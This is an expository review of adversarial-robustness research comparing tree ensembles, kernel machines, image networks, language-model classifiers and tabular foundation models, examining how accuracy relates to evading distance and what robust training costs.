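In 2016, Kantchelian and colleagues compared tree ensembles with other types of model. They trained seven classifiers on 11,876 images of handwritten 2s and 6s, then picked 100 test images that all seven labelled correctly. For each image and model, they looked for the smallest change, measured separately under the L0, L1, L2 and L∞ norms, that would alter the model's label.

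| Model | Main settings | Test error | Evading distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, L1 penalty | Penalty on the sizes of the weights | 1.5% | Exact |
| Linear, L2 penalty | Penalty on the squares of the weights | 1.5% | Exact |
| Boosted trees | 1,000 trees of depth 4 | 0.25% | Exact |
| Random forest | 80 trees, up to depth 22 | 0.20% | Exact |
| Convex polytope machine | 30 linear classifiers per class | 0.20% | Exact |
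| Neural network | Hidden layers of 60, 60 and 30 units | 0.25% | Approximate |
| Gaussian-kernel support vector machine | γ = 0.04 | 0.25% | Approximate |

The convex polytope machine has a group of linear classifiers for each of the two classes and compares the highest score from each group. The Gaussian-kernel machine scores an input by its similarity to training examples, which is exp(−γd²) for an example at L2 distance d.

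The boosted trees and the random forest were the least robust in all four norms, and negligible changes under L1 or L2 could fool them. Both linear models were harder to fool, despite their higher error rates. The kernel machine appeared to be the most robust. The neural network and the convex polytope machine were fooled at very similar distances, despite their different designs.

The linear model with an L1 penalty was much more fragile than the one with an L2 penalty. Kantchelian and colleagues attribute this to the L1 penalty, which concentrates large weights on a few pixels. The distance to a linear classifier's boundary is its score divided by a measure of its weights: the largest weight for L1 distance, the square root of the sum of squares for L2, and the sum of their sizes for L∞. For an input with a score of 1, and ignoring the limits on pixel values, this gives:

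| Weights | L1 distance | L2 distance | L∞ distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) | 4 | 2 | 1 |

Trees may suffer from an extreme form of the same problem, because each split depends on a single feature and sends the input down the other branch as soon as that feature crosses the threshold. The kernel machine's score changes much more gradually. A training example at an L2 distance of 5 from the input has a similarity of 0.37, and moving the input 0.5 further away only lowers this to 0.30.

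Clean accuracy doesn't determine robustness in these results. The random forest and the convex polytope machine had the same error rate, but the forest was easier to fool when a solver attacked both exactly. The results also don't show that high accuracy requires fragility, because the convex polytope machine was more accurate than the linear models and less fragile than the trees.

The robustness curves of the tree ensembles and the linear models must cross. With no attack, the tree ensembles classify about 99.8% of images correctly and the linear models 98.5%. But the trees' median evading distances are lower, so at some budgets an attacker can fool the trees on more than half of the 100 images and the linear models on fewer than half.

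### How much the ranking proves

The approximate distances probably overstate the robustness of the neural network and the kernel machine. Kantchelian and colleagues attacked these two models with projected gradient descent under L1, L2 and L∞. Under L0, they changed one pixel at a time and searched a grid of possible values. Either method can miss a smaller change that causes a misclassification, so the two models' lead over the trees may be smaller than it appears.

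But the trees were also less robust than both linear models and the convex polytope machine. Kantchelian and colleagues attacked those three models exactly, so a better attack on the other two models can't change that result.

More recent work supports the kernel machine's high rank, with some conditions. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) compared several kernel machines with neural networks on image datasets, using attacks from AutoAttack and another attack that needs no gradients. At similar clean accuracy, the kernel machines had higher robust accuracy than ordinarily trained networks, by up to 40 percentage points with many classes and up to 70 with two.

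They also compared distances on 388 images of clothing that every model labelled correctly. For the median image, one kernel machine was harder to fool than two small adversarially trained networks. These distances are still approximate, and robustness depends on the kernel's settings. Yadav and colleagues cite an earlier study that found support vector machines with Gaussian kernels not robust, and another in which robustness depended strongly on the kernel's smoothness. They themselves found Gaussian kernels robust only after proper tuning.

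How Kantchelian and colleagues chose the 100 images is unlikely to explain the ranking. Even if no two models misclassified the same image, requiring all seven to classify an image correctly would exclude only about 4% of the test images.

Tuning the models on the test set is a slightly bigger concern, because each model's settings were chosen for accuracy alone. A different tree depth or number of trees might have given nearly the same accuracy with larger evading distances, so the benchmark compares one version of each model, not necessarily the most robust one.

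The benchmark's most serious limit is that it covers only one easy task, telling a 2 from a 6, on which five of the seven models got at least 99.75% of the test images right. Programmers also mostly use tree ensembles on tables rather than images. A table may have far fewer features, measured in different units, and an attacker may be unable to change some of them.

### Exact distances on more datasets

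Later studies found that small changes to the input also fool ordinary tree ensembles on many other tasks. The table gives Chen and colleagues' results for the boosted trees for which they could compute the smallest such change exactly. Features are scaled from 0 to 1. The cod-rna dataset describes RNA sequences, and ijcnn1 comes from a machine-learning competition.

| Dataset | Trees | Clean accuracy | Mean L∞ evading distance |
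|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 4 | 96.4% | 0.201 |
| Digits 2 and 6 | 1,000 | 99.8% | 0.064 |
| Diabetes | 20 | 77.3% | 0.047 |
| cod-rna | 80 | 96.5% | 0.034 |
| ijcnn1 | 60 | 98.0% | 0.031 |

The breast cancer and cod-rna models are almost equally accurate, but the evading distance is about six times larger for breast cancer. The diabetes model makes many more mistakes than the ijcnn1 model but is harder to fool on the inputs it gets right. The datasets differ in many ways, so these figures don't isolate the effect of accuracy, but they show that a tree ensemble's accuracy is a poor predictor of its evading distance.

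Cascioli and colleagues calculated exact distances on ten larger datasets in 2024. They tuned XGBoost models of up to 50 trees and, because the solver was slow on random forests, limited those to 25 trees. These are the mean L∞ distances:

| Dataset | XGBoost | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
| covtype | 0.016 | 0.076 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.031 | 0.018 |
| HIGGS | 0.011 | 0.016 |
| miniboone | 0.023 | 0.027 |
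| MNIST | 0.008 | 0.006 |
| prostate | 0.020 | 0.048 |
| roadsafety | 0.005 | 0.019 |
| sensorless | 0.009 | 0.014 |
| vehicle | 0.016 | 0.016 |
| webspam | 0.002 | 0.003 |

On MNIST, where the task was to separate the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, the XGBoost distance of 0.008 is about two of the 255 steps in a pixel's brightness. The distance Chen and colleagues found for the digits 2 and 6 was eight times larger. The models differ in size as well as task, but the comparison suggests that the seven-model benchmark's easy task didn't make trees look unusually fragile, and may have made them look more robust.

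The random forests look somewhat more robust than XGBoost on seven of the ten datasets, but this comparison is weak. On six datasets, the solver reached its six-hour limit on the forests and skipped between 61% and 94% of the inputs. The search also ignored changes above a set maximum, which was larger for the forests on five datasets. The study doesn't report clean accuracy, so we can't tell whether the more accurate models were also more fragile.

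An attack that fools one decision tree doesn't always fool others of similar accuracy. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) examines a "Rashomon set", a collection of models that all perform almost as well as the best one. The researchers attacked the best tree with Kantchelian and colleagues' method and tested the other trees on the resulting inputs. Trees that differed more from the best one tended to classify more of these inputs correctly, with rank correlations above 0.7 on four of six datasets. Those trees may still be just as easy to fool with inputs designed to attack them directly.

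### Glitches

Several thresholds on the same feature can also make an ensemble's answer switch back and forth as that feature increases. *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models* (Chandra, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) calls this a glitch. In its example, a college's model considers three otherwise identical applicants and rejects the one with a grade of 8.6, accepts the one with 8.65 and rejects the one with 8.7.

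More formally, a glitch consists of three inputs, x⁻, x and x⁺, which differ in only one feature and are in increasing order. The output either falls from x⁻ to x and rises again by x⁺, or rises and then falls. Its magnitude is

smaller of the two jumps in output / distance from x⁻ to x⁺

If the output can change by at most L per unit of distance, no glitch can have a magnitude above L/2, because both changes in output have to happen between x⁻ and x⁺. A tree ensemble has no such limit, since its output can jump at a threshold.

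A glitch needs at least two thresholds on the same feature, one on each side of x. Chandra and colleagues state that these thresholds must be in different trees, but their proof doesn't establish this. A single tree that outputs "yes" up to 0.4, "no" from 0.4 to 0.5 and "yes" above 0.5 also has a glitch.

They extended the exact solver to search for all three inputs at once and found glitches in all 15 ensembles they examined, including five that other researchers had hardened against attacks. Glitches near real inputs were less common. For ijcnn1, they searched within 0.004 of 2,200 test inputs:

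| ijcnn1 model | Inputs with a label change nearby | Glitches |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 396 | 31 |
| Hardened | 258 | 34 |

Hardening reduced the number of inputs near a label change by about a third but left the number of glitches almost the same. Most of the fragility in either model doesn't involve a glitch, because an input can be fragile just by being close to a boundary where the label changes once.

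In their most striking example, a breast cancer model's predicted probability of cancer falls from 80% to 29% and then rises to 71% as the average number of concave points in the cell outlines increases from 0.0507 to 0.0526 and then 0.0539, in the dataset's units. Three oncologists confirmed that this makes no medical sense. However, the other features include a standard error of −0.6, and a standard error can't be negative, so no patient could have this record. These jumps can't affect a diagnosis unless they also occur with realistic values.

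The magnitudes that Chandra and colleagues report are also less well supported than their finding that glitches exist. Each jump in the breast cancer example is at least 0.41, and scaled features can differ by at most 1, so the magnitude must be at least 0.41. Yet the largest magnitude they list for what appears to be the same model is 0.1, from a search that ran out of time.

They conjecture that most glitches arise where there is little training data. They haven't tested this, but it would fit the view that accuracy and robustness are separate properties.

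### Trees against other models since 2016

Later research doesn't settle whether tree ensembles are still the most fragile type of model. Cascioli et al. and Chandra et al. tested only tree ensembles, and Yadav et al. tested no trees.

In *Boundary on the Table*, Kazoom, Ratzabi and colleagues (2025) developed an attack on tabular models that needs only the predicted labels. It changes the most influential features until the label changes, then moves them back towards their original values as far as it can. They report success rates above 90% on models ranging from traditional classifiers to language models. Success rates this high show that all of these models are vulnerable, but not which is hardest to fool. Newer tests that compare XGBoost with tabular foundation models rely on approximate attacks too.

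Trees are not always more fragile than other models. Moshkovitz and colleagues compared single decision trees with risk scores, which are simple models that add up a small number of points for each condition an input meets. The trees had larger mean L∞ evading distances on 10 of 13 datasets.

Six of those ten results mean little, because every feature in those six datasets is either 0 or 1. A tree places its threshold midway between 0 and 1, which gives a distance of 0.5, but no real input has a feature value of 0.5. An attacker altering a real record has to flip a feature completely, whichever model is in use.

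The comparison is more informative on the four datasets whose features are all or nearly all non-binary:

| Dataset | Tree: accuracy | Risk score: accuracy | Tree: distance | Risk score: distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 94% | 96% | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Diabetes | 74% | 76% | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Spam emails | 92% | 88% | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Ionosphere (radar signals) | 89% | 88% | 0.15 | 0.07 |

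The tree was easier to fool on three of the four datasets, though only slightly on diabetes, and about twice as hard to fool on the radar signals. On spam, it was more accurate, but its evading distance rounds to zero. These results are for single trees rather than ensembles, so they don't overturn the 2016 ranking, but they suggest that the order can change with the data.

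## Whether more accurate networks and tabular models are harder to fool

Between 2012 and 2017, researchers raised the best networks' accuracy on ImageNet from about 57% to 83% with new architectures and ordinary training, without taking attacks into account. Two studies examined whether the more accurate networks were also harder to fool and reached opposite conclusions.

### Two studies of ImageNet networks

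In *Are Accuracy and Robustness Correlated?*, Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2016) compared eight networks with error rates from 43.2% (AlexNet) down to 25.1% (ResNet-152). They picked 10,000 training images that all eight labelled correctly and attacked each network separately. Each attack calculated a single direction from the gradient at the original image, then moved the image in that direction until the network's label changed. One version used only the signs of the gradient, as FGSM does, another used its actual values, and a third also pushed the image towards the most similar wrong class.

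Fooling the more accurate networks generally took larger perturbations, under both the L2 and L∞ norms. The table gives the results for one photograph of a tiger shark, with pixel values from 0 to 255.

| Network | Error rate | L∞ distance | L2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 31.6% | 1 | 15.8 |
| GoogLeNet | 31.1% | 3 | 60.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 27.1% | 5 | 111.4 |
| ResNet-152 | 25.1% | 9 | 165.9 |

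Rozsa and colleagues think that more accurate networks learn features that separate the classes better.

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, tested 18 ImageNet networks from seven architecture families, on 1,000 validation images. They left out the images that each network got wrong. Their attacks took many small steps, and they searched for the smallest perturbation that made the network choose a particular wrong class, picked at random. AlexNet was the hardest network to fool, although it was one of the least accurate. For L∞, they fitted this line:

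distance = 0.029 × ln(error rate) + 0.062

This gives a distance of 0.038 at AlexNet's error rate and 0.011 at the error rate of NASNet, the most accurate network. The distance falls by about 0.02 each time the error rate halves. Su and colleagues suggest that a network trained to notice fine differences, such as between dog breeds, may also react more to small perturbations.

### Why the answers differ

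The choice of networks can't fully explain why the two studies disagree, because both include VGG-16 and a version of ResNet-152 and their results rank the two in opposite orders. The shark photograph needed a perturbation nine times larger on ResNet-152 than on VGG-16, but on Su and colleagues' line, VGG-16 has the larger distance, 0.026 against 0.018.

The attacks are a more likely reason. Rozsa and colleagues never recalculated the gradient, so if its direction changed as the attack altered the image, the attack took an unnecessarily long route to the decision boundary. This could make deep networks in particular look more robust than they are, if their gradients change direction faster. In Su and colleagues' tests, the one-step attack FGSM produced the attacker's chosen class less than 3% of the time, while a ten-step attack did very well on every network. A weak attack can even reverse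 a robustness ranking, as one did with tree ensembles.

The images differed too. A network may be unusually confident about images it was trained on, and the networks that fit their training data best would gain the most from this. The attackers' goals also differed, and networks may rank differently by their distance to the nearest wrong class than by their distance to a random one.

For these reasons, Su and colleagues' measurements are more convincing. But their line is weaker evidence of a general law than it looks, because they fitted it to only six of the 18 networks. These six formed the Pareto frontier, meaning no other network beat any of them on both accuracy and robustness. The more accurate of any two networks on such a frontier must be the less robust, so the line had to slope downwards. The 12 networks they left out include MobileNet-0.50-160, which had only 59.1% accuracy and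 was among the easiest to fool.

They also divided each L2 distance by the number of pixels, because the networks take images of different sizes, but this overcorrects. Suppose two networks take images 224 and 331 pixels wide, and both fail when the average pixel changes by the same amount. The wider image has 2.18 times as many pixels, so its L2 distance is 1.48 times as large. After the division, it is about a third smaller than the other network's. The L∞ distances don't have this problem.

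### Large pretrained vision models

In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 vision models, which ranged from about 20 million to 2.9 billion parameters and were trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images. The average attack success rate fell by 13.4 percentage points for each tenfold increase in model size. Attacks succeeded 10.3% of the time against DINOv2-G, the most robust model, and close to 50% of the time against the much smaller ResNet-50.

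However, these "attacks" included random changes in colour, geometric patterns laid over the image, blur, noise and artistic versions of the same objects. They did not search for a harmful perturbation, and they had no limit on the size of the change. The results show that larger models cope better with unfamiliar images, which is a different property from robust accuracy. Training for one kind of robustness can reduce the other. In *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023), which tests the two separately, adversarial training lowered ResNet-50's score on corrupted images from 23.3 to 15.3. Zimmerli and colleagues say that gradient-based attacks are needed to check whether their trends hold.

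Size has helped much less where researchers have used optimised attacks. *Dithering Defense* (2026) attacked three sizes of vision transformer, the largest with 300 million parameters, on the task of finding photographs of the same building. Without a defence, all three scored below 1.6% under every attack. Fooling the larger models might still take slightly larger perturbations, which scores this close to zero would not show, but their size gave them no useful protection at the perturbation budgets tested.

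The kind of pretraining may matter more. *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* (2025) trained only a linear classifier on the internal features of a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from images. On CIFAR-10, this classifier was about as accurate as other pretrained classifiers and more robust, without adversarial training. However, the other classifiers set a low standard for robustness, since three of them had clean accuracies of 79% to 87% but only 3% to 18% under attack.

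### Text classifiers of increasing size

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) provide a better test of scale in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, because they used optimised attacks on models of many sizes. They turned language models into classifiers by training each on 20,000 labelled examples. The Pythia models ranged from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, and the Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 14 billion.

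A norm is not much use for text, so the budget was a fixed number of extra tokens (words or pieces of words) at the end of the input. Their main attack, GCG, works like this:

1. Add ten arbitrary tokens to the text.
2. Use the gradient to list single-token replacements that look likely to cause a mistake.
3. Try them out and keep the best one.
4. Repeat for a set number of rounds.

Two of the six tasks are designed so that the extra tokens cannot change the true label. For the other four, the researchers checked a sample by hand.

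The effect of size depended on the task. These are the results for Pythia:

| Task | Clean accuracy, smallest model | Clean accuracy, largest model | Effect of size on attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a film review positive? | 86.1% | 95.5% | Fell from almost 100% to under 20% |
| Is an email spam? | 98.0% | 99.0% | Rose between 124 million and 6.7 billion parameters |
| Is the first word longer than the second? | 87.6% | 96.0% | No clear change |

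For film reviews, robust accuracy therefore rose from almost zero to at least about 76%, without any robust training. On the word-length task, accuracy rose by more than eight points, but the models were no harder to fool. Robust accuracy can still rise a little on that task because the larger model gets more of the original inputs right. With Qwen2.5, size seemed to help on film reviews and on judging whether a reply is harmless, but not on spam.

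Even the film-review result depends on how much computation the attacker uses, because attack success rose steadily with computation for models of every size. The researchers also used different attack strengths on different tasks to avoid scores near 0% or 100%, so success rates aren't comparable across tasks.

### Why tabular attacks need rules

An attacker can usually change one pixel without making an image impossible, but changing one value in a table may require changing others. Suppose a bank's records give the amount, length, interest rate and monthly payment of each loan. A loan of 12,000 over 36 months at 1% a month has a monthly payment of about 399. If an attacker changes only the payment, to 350, the record no longer describes a possible loan, and a simple check would reject it. To get that payment at the same rate and length, the applicant would have to borrow about 10,540 instead.

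Other rules are simpler. A salary can't be negative, a customer can't have more open accounts than accounts in total, and an attacker may be unable to change some values, such as past defaults.

An attack that ignores these rules can exaggerate a model's weakness by counting impossible rows as successes. But discarding the impossible rows afterwards can hide real weaknesses, because the attack may have missed a valid row nearby. The rules therefore have to be part of the search. CAPGD, a version of PGD for tables, does this by maximising

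loss − sum of the penalties for broken rules

For the rule about accounts, for example, the penalty could be the number of open accounts minus the total, or zero if that is negative. After each step, CAPGD also repairs the row to obey the rules.

CAA, a stronger attack, runs CAPGD and then an evolutionary search. The search keeps a population of altered rows and favours those that make the correct label less probable, stay close to the original and break fewer rules.

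### Tabular foundation models

Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, used both attacks on TabPFNv2 and TabICL, two foundation models pretrained on artificial tables. The labelled example rows these models read are called the context. The researchers compared the two models with seven others on three datasets: loan applications (28 features and 9 rules), web addresses that may be phishing (63 features and 14 rules) and intensive-care patients (186 features and 31 rules).

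The measure, called robust accuracy, covers only the positive class, such as phishing addresses, so it is recall under attack. A model that labelled every row positive would score 100%. The table shows recall before and after CAA, with a budget of 0.5, for six of the nine models. STG is a neural network that learns which features to use, and TabNet is another network designed for tables.

| Model | Loans | Web addresses | Intensive care |
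|---|---|---|---|
| STG | 66.0% → 52.6% | 93.3% → 56.9% | 77.6% → 63.6% |
| TabNet | 67.5% → 0.3% | 93.4% → 9.1% | 79.7% → 5.5% |
| Random forest | 64.6% → 27.5% | 95.9% → 48.3% | 49.3% → 11.0% |
| XGBoost | 67.9% → 10.3% | 97.4% → 16.3% | 80.4% → 35.7% |
| TabPFNv2 | 59.7% → 9.0% | 97.1% → 25.2% | 70.7% → 30.8% |
| TabICL | 59.6% → 10.2% | 96.7% → 20.2% | 75.5% → 30.5% |

On every dataset, STG was the most robust of the nine models and the least accurate by the Matthews correlation coefficient, which accounts for both false positives and false negatives. The other models don't show the same apparent trade-off. TabNet was the second-least accurate on the intensive-care data and by far the easiest to fool. On web addresses, STG and TabNet had almost the same clean recall, 93.3% and 93.4%, but very different recall under attack.

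The foundation models and XGBoost are too close to rank with confidence, since the attacks probably missed many successful perturbations. XGBoost's trees have no useful gradient, so only CAA's evolutionary search works on them. On the web address data, both foundation models' recall under attack more than halved when the search ran for 200 rounds instead of 50. On the loan data, altered rows designed to fool another network, VIME, reduced TabICL's recall to 8.8%, slightly lower than its recall under the attack designed for TabICL.

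Increasing the foundation models' context from 1,000 to 10,000 example rows made little difference to their robustness in most cases, but it made TabPFNv2 much easier to fool on loans.

### Three accurate detectors of network attacks

The comparison by Nassiri and colleagues is useful here because clean accuracy hardly varied. They gave TabPFN-2.5, TabICL and XGBoost the same 2,000 labelled rows of network traffic, tested them on 1,000 others and repeated this five times. The table shows each model's clean accuracy and how much more often the attack fooled it than random noise with the same budget did, in percentage points. The budgets, in brackets, are L∞ distances in standard deviations of each feature.

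| Model | CIC-IDS2017: clean accuracy | CIC-IDS2017: attack minus noise | N-BaIoT: clean accuracy | N-BaIoT: attack minus noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-2.5 | 99.8% | 38.0 (0.20) | 99.9% | 54.3 (0.30) |
| TabICL | 99.8% | 35.1 (0.05) | 99.96% | 51.4 (0.50) |
| XGBoost | 99.6% | 38.5 (0.30) | 99.9% | 52.0 (0.10) |

XGBoost had near-perfect clean accuracy on N-BaIoT, but at a budget of only 0.10 the attack fooled it on at least 52% of the rows it had classified correctly, which leaves a robust accuracy of at most 48%. The 52% is a lower bound because an attack's success rate is at least as high as its lead over noise.

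Fragility also varied where accuracy was equal. At a budget of 0.05, the attack on TabICL outperformed noise by 35.1 points on CIC-IDS2017 but by only 0.1 points on N-BaIoT, probably because neither had much effect there. The table's figures use different budgets, so they don't show which model is the most robust.

The attack didn't keep related features consistent with each other, so some altered rows may describe impossible traffic, such as a connection whose average packet is longer than its longest one. This could make the models look more fragile than they are.

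Nassiri and colleagues' attack also relied on a substitute network, which could make the models look more robust than they are. In Djilani and colleagues' tests on web addresses, rows designed to fool TabPFNv2 reduced XGBoost's recall only to 53.1%, while a direct attack reduced it to 16.3%. Using a substitute probably weakened Nassiri and colleagues' attack less, because each of their substitutes imitated the model under attack.

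*A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (Biloš, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) found that similarly accurate models can fail in different ways. TabPFNv2, TabICLv2 and Mitra had clean accuracies between 88.1% and 88.8% on 24 datasets. When the researchers replaced every value with its rank in its column, accuracy fell by 8.0 points for TabPFNv2 and 10.1 for TabICLv2, but only 0.4 for Mitra, which already converts values to a similar form. When they rescaled the data so that the directions with the most variation no longer stood out, TabICLv2 lost the least, 5.0 points, and Mitra lost 8.9. Most of the tests altered the context rather than making a small change to one test row, so those tests don't measure robust accuracy.

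### What a correlation can show about cause

A buyer can use the correlation between accuracy and robustness across existing models to judge whether the more accurate ones are usually harder to fool. But those models also differ in size, architecture, training data and much else, so a programmer can't infer from the correlation whether making a particular model more accurate would make it harder to fool.

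In Zimmerli and colleagues' results, a tenfold increase in training data, considered on its own, went with a 3.2-point fall in attack success. But larger models usually had more training data (the correlation was 0.59). When the researchers included both in one formula, the fall linked to data shrank to 0.5 points, while the fall linked to model size stayed at 12.5. Most of the apparent benefit of data may have come from size, or from something else that large models have in common.

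Su and colleagues found that deeper ResNets, DenseNets and Inception networks were slightly more robust under L∞ than shallower ones of the same family. The deeper networks were also more accurate, so accuracy and robustness rose together within these families, even though more accurate networks tended to be less robust across families. Because networks in the same family had similar robustness, the 18 networks are closer to seven independent observations than to 18.

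Experimenters have to change one thing at a time to find causes. The Pythia tests come closest to this, because those models share a design and pretraining data and differ mainly in size. But experimenters can change accuracy only through something like size, data or training time, and each of these may affect robustness differently. The same change can also have different effects on different tasks. Larger Pythia models were more accurate on both film reviews and word lengths, but harder to fool only on film reviews.

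## How much accuracy robust training costs

Robust training deliberately changes a model's robustness, so comparing the same type of model with and without it shows how much accuracy falls as robustness rises. For tree ensembles, the loss ranges from nothing to more than eight percentage points. It is usually larger for image networks.

### Adversarial boosting

Boosting builds an ensemble one tree at a time, and each new tree corrects the errors of the trees before it. Kantchelian and colleagues hardened their boosted trees, which separate handwritten 2s from 6s, by attacking the unfinished ensemble before adding each tree:

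1. For each of the 11,876 training images, search for a change to at most 28 pixels that brings the current ensemble as close as possible to a mistake, or makes it as wrong as possible.
2. Add the altered images to the originals, with the correct labels.
3. Fit the next tree to this doubled training set.
4. Replace the altered images with new ones and repeat, for 1,000 trees in all.

The 28-pixel budget equals the length of the image's diagonal and is too small to turn a 2 into a 6. The procedure needs more than 11 million attacks, far too many for the exact solver, so Kantchelian and colleagues wrote a fast approximate attack that repeatedly changes whichever single pixel moves the score the most.

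The hardened boosted trees had an error rate of 0.20%, compared with 0.25% for the ordinary ones (four mistakes instead of five), though they were also deeper. Under L0, the norm used in training, the hardened model was harder to fool than the Gaussian-kernel machine, the most robust of the original seven models. But under L1, L2 and L∞, it was easier to fool than the ordinary boosted trees.

The losses under the other three norms are better established than the gain. The solver couldn't finish on the hardened model, so that model's reported distances are upper limits, and the true distances may be smaller. Under those three norms, even the upper limits were below the ordinary model's distances.

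Chen and colleagues suggest that the earliest trees are the cause. The program fits them before the ensemble has been trained on many attacks, and they stay unchanged in the final model. Adversarial training of a network doesn't have this problem, because it can keep adjusting every parameter. The choice of norm may matter too. A model can resist large changes to a few pixels by basing its decision on many pixels, but an L∞ attacker can change all of those at once.

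### Choosing splits for the worst case

Chen and colleagues build robustness into every tree by changing how the program scores a split. Each split gets the lowest score an attacker could cause by moving examples within ε of the threshold to the other side.

Suppose a node holds four negative and four positive examples, and a threshold of 0.50 on the first feature separates them perfectly. The attacker's budget is 0.1. One negative example has a value of 0.45 and one positive example has a value of 0.55, so the attacker can move either across the threshold. The other six are too far from the threshold for the attacker to move them across it.

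| What the attacker does | Left group | Right group | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 negative | 4 positive | 1.00 |
| Puts both on the right | 3 negative | 1 negative, 4 positive | 0.55 |
| Puts both on the left | 4 negative, 1 positive | 3 positive | 0.55 |
| Swaps them | 3 negative, 1 positive | 1 negative, 3 positive | 0.19 |

The robust score of this split is 0.19. Suppose a split on the second feature puts one negative example on the wrong side but has no examples near its threshold, so its gain is 0.55 with or without an attack. Ordinary training picks the first feature. Robust training picks the second, which lowers clean accuracy from 100% to 87.5% and raises robust accuracy from 75% to 87.5%.

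With only two examples near the threshold, the table covers every possible arrangement. With 20, there are about a million arrangements, and finding the worst one is NP-hard in general. For boosted trees, Chen and colleagues check just four cases however many examples are nearby: no example moves, all the nearby ones go right, all go left, or all switch sides. This adds little computation to each split, but it can miss the worst arrangement and so overrate a fragile split.

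For single trees, the method uses a closer approximation. A split gains nothing if both groups have the same mix of classes, so the program moves examples near the split to make the two mixes as similar as it can.

### Large gains for free, small gains at a high price

The table compares boosted ensembles with the same number of trees, trained with and without the robust rule. It reports the mean L∞ distance found by the approximate label-only attack, so it may understate the benefit of robust training.

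| Dataset | Training budget | Clean accuracy, ordinary → robust | Evading distance, ordinary → robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.3 | 96.4% → 97.8% | 0.215 → 0.411 |
| Diabetes | 0.2 | 77.3% → 78.6% | 0.060 → 0.139 |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 98.0% → 98.0% | 0.072 → 0.373 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | 90.3% → 90.3% | 0.049 → 0.156 |
| Digits 2 and 6 | 0.3 | 99.8% → 99.7% | 0.168 → 0.406 |
| webspam | 0.05 | 99.2% → 98.3% | 0.024 → 0.049 |
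| Sensorless | 0.05 | 99.7% → 98.7% | 0.023 → 0.035 |
| ijcnn1 | 0.1 | 98.0% → 95.9% | 0.047 → 0.054 |
| covtype | 0.2 | 87.7% → 84.7% | 0.061 → 0.081 |
| HIGGS | 0.05 | 76.0% → 70.9% | 0.014 → 0.022 |
| cod-rna | 0.2 | 96.5% → 88.0% | 0.053 → 0.062 |

Accuracy fell on seven of the eleven datasets and rose on two. Each increase was two more correctly classified records, in test sets of 137 and 154, so both could easily be chance. Chen and colleagues suggest that a real increase is possible because the rule prefers thresholds with few examples nearby, which makes it less sensitive to noise in the training data, and because its lower scores make it more cautious about splitting.

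A larger loss of accuracy did not bring more robustness. On MNIST the evading distance grew fivefold with no loss of accuracy, while on cod-rna the model lost 8.5 points and the distance grew by only 17%. The exact solver shows a larger increase for cod-rna, from 0.034 to 0.054, but that is still a small gain for such a large loss.

The training budget may have been too large for some datasets. On all six datasets where accuracy fell by at least 0.9 points, the robust model's mean evading distance was below the training budget. For cod-rna, the model was trained against changes of 0.2, but changes of about 0.06 were enough to fool it. A smaller budget might have preserved more accuracy without giving up much robustness.

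### Robust trees since 2019

Later methods changed how trees respond to an attack. GROOT, a 2021 method by Vos and Verwer, finds the exact worst case for each split quickly enough to use in random forests. Treant optimises the loss under attack, which takes much longer. Robust Boost changes the boosting procedure so each new tree improves the whole ensemble's predictions under attack.

Most of these methods still choose one split at a time. Once the training program has moved an example to the worst side of a threshold, later splits must treat it as being on that side, even if an attacker would perturb it differently against the finished tree. In *Adversarially Robust Decision Tree Relabeling*, Vos and Verwer (2023) partly correct for this after the tree is built by keeping the splits and changing only the leaf labels.

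The program finds which leaves an attacker could make each training example reach. If two examples with different labels can reach the same leaf, no labelling of the leaves can classify both correctly under attack. The program finds the smallest set of examples to exclude so that no such conflicts remain, then labels the leaves to classify the rest correctly under attack.

Relabelling raised average robust accuracy for ordinary forests on all ten datasets except where the change was too small to matter, but the gain was sometimes hollow. These are four of the results for ordinary random forests, with L∞ budgets of 0.1 for breast cancer and 0.05 for the others:

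| Dataset | Share of the larger class | Clean accuracy, before → after | Robust accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ionosphere | 64% | 92.6% → 93.2% | 81.2% → 87.2% |
| Breast cancer | 65% | 96.8% → 96.9% | 90.8% → 93.0% |
| Parkinson's disease | 75% | 91.3% → 75.9% | 50.8% → 74.9% |
| Biodegradable chemicals | 66% | 86.8% → 66.3% | 17.3% → 66.3% |

On the chemicals dataset, the relabelled ordinary forest's clean and robust accuracies both equal the share of the larger class, so it almost certainly gives the same answer for every input. Relabelling a GROOT forest gave 78.1% robust accuracy on the same data, so the ordinary forest's splits caused the problem. Across single trees, boosted trees and forests, relabelling lowered clean accuracy in 21 of 30 cases.

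In *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*, Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos (2025) tuned the ordinary models as well as the robust ones for both clean and robust accuracy, which makes their comparison fairer in that respect. They set each dataset's L∞ budget so that attacks would make an ordinary random forest misclassify about 10% of the inputs it got right. The table gives median clean and robust accuracy over seven runs for an ordinary forest and three of the robust methods. "Robust forest" is a random forest that uses the split rule of Chen and colleagues.

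| Dataset and budget | Ordinary forest | GROOT forest | Robust forest | Robust Boost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine, 0.05 | 97% / 86% | 97% / 86% | 95% / 88% | 94% / 83% |
| Ionosphere, 0.04 | 92% / 83% | 94% / 92% | 94% / 88% | 92% / 90% |
| German credit, 0.06 | 73% / 70% | 70% / 69% | 74% / 71% | 73% / 72% |
| Adult income, 0.0033 | 85% / 84% | 85% / 84% | 85% / 85% | 85% / 85% |
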